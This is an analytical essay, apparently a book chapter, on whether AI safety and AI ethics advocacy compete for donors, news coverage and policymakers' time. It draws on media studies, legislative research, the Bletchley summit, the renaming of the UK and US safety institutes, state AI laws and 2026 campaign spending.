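The difference between worry and attention matters for funding because people often give when something prompts them. Suppose someone is equally worried about bias and extinction, and donates £50 whenever a news story moves her. In a month when an open letter makes all the stories about extinction, she gives the £50 to a safety group. A survey would show that she is as worried about bias as before, even though the ethics group did not get her donation. News coverage has much less effect on a foundation with an ethics programme, because its staff will consider the group's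 renewal on the scheduled date regardless. So attention should matter most for groups that depend on small donors, and for foundations that are still choosing what to fund. Ministers and legislators may also respond more to attention than to worry, because they act on the issues that are brought to them.

### How much of the news was about extinction

If existential risk got little press coverage, it can't have taken much attention from other AI risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, which includes the whole surge of 2023. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and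 cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and found a similar result using a different classification. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also emphasised these risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI. The two studies draw on the same news database for the same period, so the second adds little independent confirmation. Both also leave out most paywalled articles and count an inside-page item the same as a front-page warning from Hinton. Still, this sample shows little sign that extinction drowned out every other risk in public discussion, as critics claimed in 2023.

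### Safety campaigners and concrete harms

Jecker and colleagues complained that catastrophe "sells too well", but some people in AI safety have concluded that it hardly sells. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who count themselves part of the AI safety community, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, so everyone saw each message about three times.

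Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. This method avoids the problem with ratings because it forces a choice, but the scores are only relative. They don't measure whether any of the messages would get someone to sign a petition, and focus groups suggested that people who fear for their jobs rarely think of politics as the answer. No one tested whether hearing about extinction first made the message about jobs less compelling.

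Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023 but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that month. If the story caused both increases, a present harm raised interest in regulation more than the open letters had, and perhaps helped AI safety as well. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, and a single month is weak evidence.

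They therefore advise campaigners to begin with harms people already care about and use that concern to win laws on safety testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertisements about children and jobs fit this advice. The strategy reverses the expanding-pie model by using concern about present harms to build support for AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that it may not work, because legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots.

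Such campaigns would help some AI ethics causes more than others. Bias and surveillance were not among the six themes, and messages about inequality did poorly. Campaigners who follow the test results will talk about children's chatbots and office jobs, and will have little reason to mention facial recognition systems that misidentify black suspects.

### Who pays for AI journalism

Safety donors also pay for reporting. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism promised newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the centre as close to the AI safety movement. The centre already runs a one-year fellowship that trains journalists and places them for nine months at outlets that have included CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to its *Fellowship* page. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*,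 an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts the centre's funding since 2022 at $26 million, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn.

The coverage the Tarbell Center wants would serve both fields, though not equally. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the center's priorities, which include the accountability of the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, China and the effects of AI on work. Reporting on jobs covers a present harm, and an investigation of a company's lobbying could help anyone who wants that company regulated. The list does not include discrimination, surveillance or the systems that courts and welfare agencies buy from smaller firms. Reporters have done some of their most important work for AI ethics on those systems, and Allaham and colleagues mention the Dutch child benefit scandal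 and the risk scores used by American judges as examples. A proposal for another investigation like those might still qualify as incident reporting.

Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms, so its priorities affect who gets a grant more than what the recipients publish. Its first two grants were $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Neither recipient has to favour AI safety or AI ethics, and a reporter on the NPR team could, for example, spend a year on police software.

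AI companies fund journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google has. Tarbell's $10 million is smaller, but it pays specifically for coverage of AI, and the centre aims to spend it in just over a year.

If the grants create reporting jobs that would not otherwise exist, AI safety's donors will have made room for more AI stories, and ethics could gain coverage even though the list of priorities mostly omits it. Mowshowitz, who reviewed Tarbell favourably in 2025, was unsure that the field needed more such support, since technology reporting was already growing every day. A newsroom that was already going to hire an AI reporter can put Tarbell's money towards that salary and spend its own on something else, so the additional stories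 may be about other subjects, such as local courts or football.

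## Whether policymakers' time and agency mandates are fixed

If the fixed-pool model fits anywhere, it should fit legislators' time. Unlike a newsroom, which can use a grant to hire another reporter, a legislature can't use one to add a month to its session. Its leaders decide what reaches a vote, and its members rely on small staffs who cover many subjects at once.

### Where bills start to compete

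Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, describes the shortage of time as worst at the end of the legislative process. Committees can work on many issues at once, but to make a decision, an institution has to turn to one issue at a time, a change political scientists call the "serial shift". One committee could spend a week on a bill about tenant-screening software while another worked on a bill about testing advanced models, without either delaying the other. The two bills would compete only when both needed time on the Senate floor before the summer recess.

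Bill counts show the same narrowing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, but only 14 became law. Introducing a bill takes a member little effort, so the growth in proposals does not show that either field got more of the time needed to pass laws. Axios (2024) reported in February that Congress had only a short window to act on AI before that year's elections. House members were still waiting for their leaders to approve an AI working group.

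Hearings are more common than floor votes, but committees do not always use them to consider a law. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, examined 21,830 congressional hearings from 1971 to 2010. Only 309 were about science and technology. Those hearings averaged eight witnesses and 31% considered a proposed solution, compared with 11 witnesses and 44% across all subjects. That share also fell faster in science and technology than in any other field. The data end long before ChatGPT, but they suggest that a committee could hold a dramatic hearing on extinction or bias without bringing a law any closer. A committee can also split a hearing between the two fields more easily than a vote, for example by inviting four witnesses from each.

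AI safety and AI ethics may not be each other's main rivals for a government's attention. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, studied the annual speeches in which the governments of six countries set out their priorities. When a speech focused on the core subjects of the economy, defence, foreign affairs or the running of government, it covered fewer other subjects, though the core subjects did not take space from one another. Health, the environment and civil liberties got more space when the core subjects were less urgent.

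Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Whatever the reason, attention is spread less evenly across topics if defence grows from 30% to 60% of a speech, while it is spread more evenly if transport grows from nothing to 2%. Jennings and colleagues argue that a topic's size alone does not explain their results. If they are right, it matters a lot how officials classify an AI risk. Officials are likely to group AI-designed weapons with defence and biased hiring software with civil liberties. In a war or a recession, the hiring software would lose its place on the agenda even if nobody worried about extinction from AI.

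Agency mandates can preserve such choices for years. The Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body, first met in October 2026. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to Hashim and Irwin. Discrimination is not on that list, so the people writing the report have little reason to look for it. But in the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using consumer-protection law rather than a new mandate. A narrow federal mandate does less damage to AI ethics work where other officials can already act.

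### An experiment with state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on what makes legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The emails also emphasised either AI's ethical implications or economic and technological competition. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

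Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%, according to the abstract of the resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Legislators of both parties engaged with the ethical emails as much as the economic ones. This is encouraging for ethics groups, which compete for politicians' interest with issues as compelling as jobs and rivalry with China.

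The experiment did not test the distraction argument, though. None of the emails was about extinction, and each office received only one, so nobody had to choose between two. A follow-up could send half the offices a warning about extinction and then invite all of them to a session on hiring algorithms. The fixed-pool model predicts fewer sign-ups from the offices that got the warning, and the expanding-pie model predicts more. Even then, the result may not show how staff divide their time on legislation, since a click takes them a few seconds and a bill can take months.

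Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more with the emails. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, so competition for time is probably fiercest there. Capacity also helps explain which states adopt AI laws to protect consumers and which adopt them to promote economic development, according to research by Chinnu Parinandi that Grossmann presents in *Making AI policy*.

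Policymakers' knowledge of AI is also limited. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 1,028 local officials in two waves, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Support for regulating AI rose between the waves, especially among Republicans. The rise is consistent with the expanding-pie model, but ChatGPT could have caused it without the headlines about extinction. One of the policies the officials favoured would require AI systems to be "safe, robust, and fair", so their answers don't show whether they had AI safety or AI ethics in mind.

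Even if AI gets more of policymakers' attention, AI ethics may not benefit. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared what the American public and federal policymakers said about AI over time. Public attention to AI led policymakers to pay more attention to AI in general, but not to its ethical implications. The public had influence only when it discussed AI's economic side. Public alarm could therefore lead more officials to work on AI without drawing more attention to bias.

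### Three roundtables out of four

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had to divide a fixed amount of ministers' time among AI's risks. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* set out two main concerns, the misuse of advanced AI and the loss of control over it. Three of the first day's four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered almost everything else, and the *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality under that one heading.

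So ethics got about a quarter of the discussion of risks. It is harder to say how much it would have got without the fear of extreme risks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, would probably not have called a world summit on biased software, so there might have been no roundtables at all. Ministers could have spent those two days on other things, but few would have chosen algorithmic discrimination.

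The fourth roundtable did support some ethics concerns. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the discussions, reports that participants concluded that existing advanced AI already threatened democracy, civil rights and fairness. They wanted governments to clarify how current privacy and liability rules applied to it. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but they could not rule one out for future models.

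American senators divided their time differently that autumn. Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, including Heinrich, held nine private forums on AI. One was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered workers, elections, privacy and high-impact uses in areas such as health and finance. AlgorithmWatch had cited the fellow in Heinrich's office as a sign of AI safety's influence, but extinction was not the forums' main subject.

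On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute to test new models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's longer policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for the institute's tests, including societal impacts such as privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. A summit devoted mostly to extreme risks thus produced a new state body whose job included testing advanced models for bias, much as the expanding-pie model would predict.

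### Why the British institute dropped bias

The arrangement lasted 15 months, until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

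Much of the safety work survived, which at first makes this look like AI safety displacing AI ethics. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of Parliament's technology committee that the government could not ignore possible harm from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and still lists alignment and control among its research areas.

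But nothing in Kyle's letter suggests that bias work was using up staff or money that safety needed. He justified the change by national security and by what the public expected of the institute. He also gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. These are present harms, so he was not abandoning present harms to focus on future ones. He kept crime, weapons and loss of control in the institute's remit and dropped discrimination and speech.

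A change of politics explains that selection better than competition between the two fields does. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's message closely resembled the Trump administration's calls to be less averse to risk in AI. He made the announcement just after a Paris summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation. The press release that removed bias from the institute's remit also dropped "safety" from its name. Technology experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* thought the government was turning away from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on the institute's new partnership with defence scientists and the dangers of using advanced AI in national security.

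It is unclear how much ethics lost in practice. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy paper, which promised bias testing, but the institute may never have done much of that testing. Some work on present harms has continued. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers AI's growing power to persuade people and reports that over a third of British citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

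Kyle's letter assigned work on bias to other parts of his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The previous government launched it in 2023 with about £400,000, well under 1% of what the institute now receives each year. A researcher studying discrimination could still apply to the department, but would not get the institute's early access to new models.

### A loss for both fields in Washington

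The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2025, under the new administration, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners revised terms that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

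Officials removed safety and fairness language together, although in a strictly fixed pool safety should have gained when fairness disappeared. We would expect them to remove both if, as Mowshowitz says, they dislike anything associated with AI ethics.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, mention the renaming as one sign that AI policy had become more partisan. They had surveyed 129 state legislators and followed several AI bills from 2019 to 2022, when the two parties often cooperated. Neither party yet owned the issue, and a sponsor could choose which policy area to place a bill in, which they call "subsystem shopping". For example, a rule for an algorithm might cause less conflict as an insurance matter than as a matter of racial justice.

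Once officials came to dislike the name "safety", researchers could present much of their safety work as security. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the renamed centre the task of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. It also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. Research on whether a model could help build a weapon could continue under the security heading, while research on whether a model treated black and white applicants alike had no similar alternative. Both fields had lost ground, but safety recovered some of it because of the administration's priorities rather than limited capacity at NIST.

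### Putting both fields' concerns in one measure

A president can avoid shifting attention from one issue to the next by giving work to many agencies at once. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. It also gave other departments tasks on civil rights, tenant screening and the treatment of workers. The officials who checked models for dangerous abilities were seldom the people who would otherwise have investigated a landlord's software. Buolamwini, who had recently criticized talk of hypothetical risks for diverting legislators' attention, praised the order's breadth.

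The order is good evidence that the White House was still interested in present harms despite alarm about extinction, but weaker evidence that the alarm helped. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so staff already had ethics proposals to draw on. Combining safety and ethics in one order also had a drawback, because both fields lost their provisions when President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office.

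In the European Union's AI Act, the ethics provisions came first. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mostly concerned uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT was released, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest for those that might pose "systemic risk". They did not remove the earlier rules to make room for the new ones, and AI safety benefited from a bill that was already under consideration.

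The fears of 2023 may also have helped advance the Act. That April, members of the European Parliament working on it published an open letter in which they disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political action. This is close to Narayanan's point that the two coalitions had benefited from each other without cooperating.

Time ran short at the end of the AI Act negotiations. Negotiators settled the final text in a marathon session in December 2023, and the time they spent on general-purpose models was not available for facial recognition. The Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places but had to accept exceptions for the police. However, national governments wanted those exceptions and would presumably have fought for them even if the Act had ignored general-purpose models. The Act also continues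 to take up officials' time after its passage, because they still have to write guidance and enforce it. Work on the rules for general-purpose models may move at a different speed from work on the rules for uses such as facial recognition.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In a letter opposing this moratorium, published by the California State Assembly (2025), legislators complained that its definition of AI was as broad as the word "transportation". The moratorium threatened both AI safety and AI ethics, because a clause that broad could block laws on testing advanced models as well as laws on biased hiring software.

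People who agreed on little else opposed the moratorium. The Californian letter, signed by members of both parties, emphasised harms including AI-made child abuse material, fake nude images of pupils, and companion chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with children, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. States remained free to pass laws on catastrophic risk partly because legislators cared about children. Concern about a present harm helped AI safety politically, as it did in the campaign messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

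The moratorium was an easy case for cooperation because opponents only had to stop one clause. They did not have to agree on what should replace the state laws, and a single vote protected all of those laws. The fight also took time that both fields could have spent on new laws, so the victory did more to preserve existing laws than to add new ones.

The threat has kept returning. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, counts two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, followed by a White House framework in March 2026. The administration defended the framework by criticising "woke" laws, including Colorado's AI Act, which addresses discrimination by automated systems, and New York's RAISE Act, which addresses severe risks from the most advanced models. The administration's supporters evidently saw the two fields as part of the same problem.

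A compromise could still divide AI safety and AI ethics advocates. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national framework called the Great American AI Act (WLF, 2026). Negotiators on any such bill have to decide which risks it will cover and which state laws it will leave alone. Suppose they accept strict testing of advanced models in return for overriding every state law on automated discrimination. AI safety would then gain directly from a deal that set AI ethics back, even though advocates for both had fought the moratorium together. This is a more plausible form of competition than a shortage of hearing days, because negotiators can grant one side's demand in exchange for dropping the other's.

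### California passes two kinds of law

California's legislature passed major laws on both AI safety and AI ethics in 2025. One requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The other requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take other steps to protect children. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk the year before, signed both within about two weeks of each other.

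Mostly different people worked on the two bills. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the law on advanced models. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that has also campaigned on deepfakes. Steve Padilla, a senator from San Diego, led the chatbot bill, with support from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. The Assembly's privacy committee considered both bills before they reached the floor. Legislators and committees can therefore work on such bills in parallel, and the legislature evidently had room to pass both.

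Chatbots that harm children are a present harm, but AI ethics was built on other subjects. Bills closer to its older concerns did less well. Newsom vetoed one that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He also vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots. He objected that both were too broad, and he did not say that signing the law on advanced models had made him less willing to regulate further. Signing one contested AI law may have made him feel freer to refuse another, but the same reasoning would apply to the chatbot law he signed.

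Workers did gain some protection through regulation. In October 2025, rules from the state's civil rights regulators took effect, applying discrimination law to automated hiring systems. The regulators already had authority over employment discrimination, so they didn't need a new law or floor time in the legislature.

Legislators can also save time by copying bill language from each other. In a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", Democrats from several states share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). A member with one aide can start from a finished text rather than drafting one, which eases the limit on staff time, though mainly for the bills that circulate. If the chat's members mostly share rules for advanced models, as its name suggests, it will save them time on safety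 bills but not on a bill about benefit fraud software.

### Election money in 2026

Campaign spending can affect how officials use their time by helping to decide who holds office. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), entered the 2026 elections to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin report that it started with more than $100 million but had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October and had a little over $20 million left. It had spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation running for Congress in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

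Committees aligned with AI safety were growing as the election approached. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Wiener, who was now running for Congress. These figures come from individual announcements and do not cover the whole campaign.

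Campaign filings record who paid and which candidate the money helped or hurt, but not whether the advertisements were about catastrophe or present harms. Candidates' positions are not a reliable way to infer what the advertisements said. Leading the Future itself, for example, spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

The Future of Life Institute's advertisements earlier in the year featured children and jobs. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, instead called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described it as "the existential crisis of our time". He said this three weeks before the election, so he presumably does not expect it to lose him votes, even though existential risk came last among the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested a year earlier.

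Ethics groups could gain from members of Congress whom safety donors helped to elect. Wiener, for example, would bring experience of writing AI law, and an aide hired to work on advanced models could also read a bill on tenant screening. But each new member will have a small staff and a few priorities. Hashim and Irwin's account of the election money includes no committee set up by AI ethics organisations. So when those organisations ask for a meeting in January 2027, safety donors and their advisers may already know the staff.
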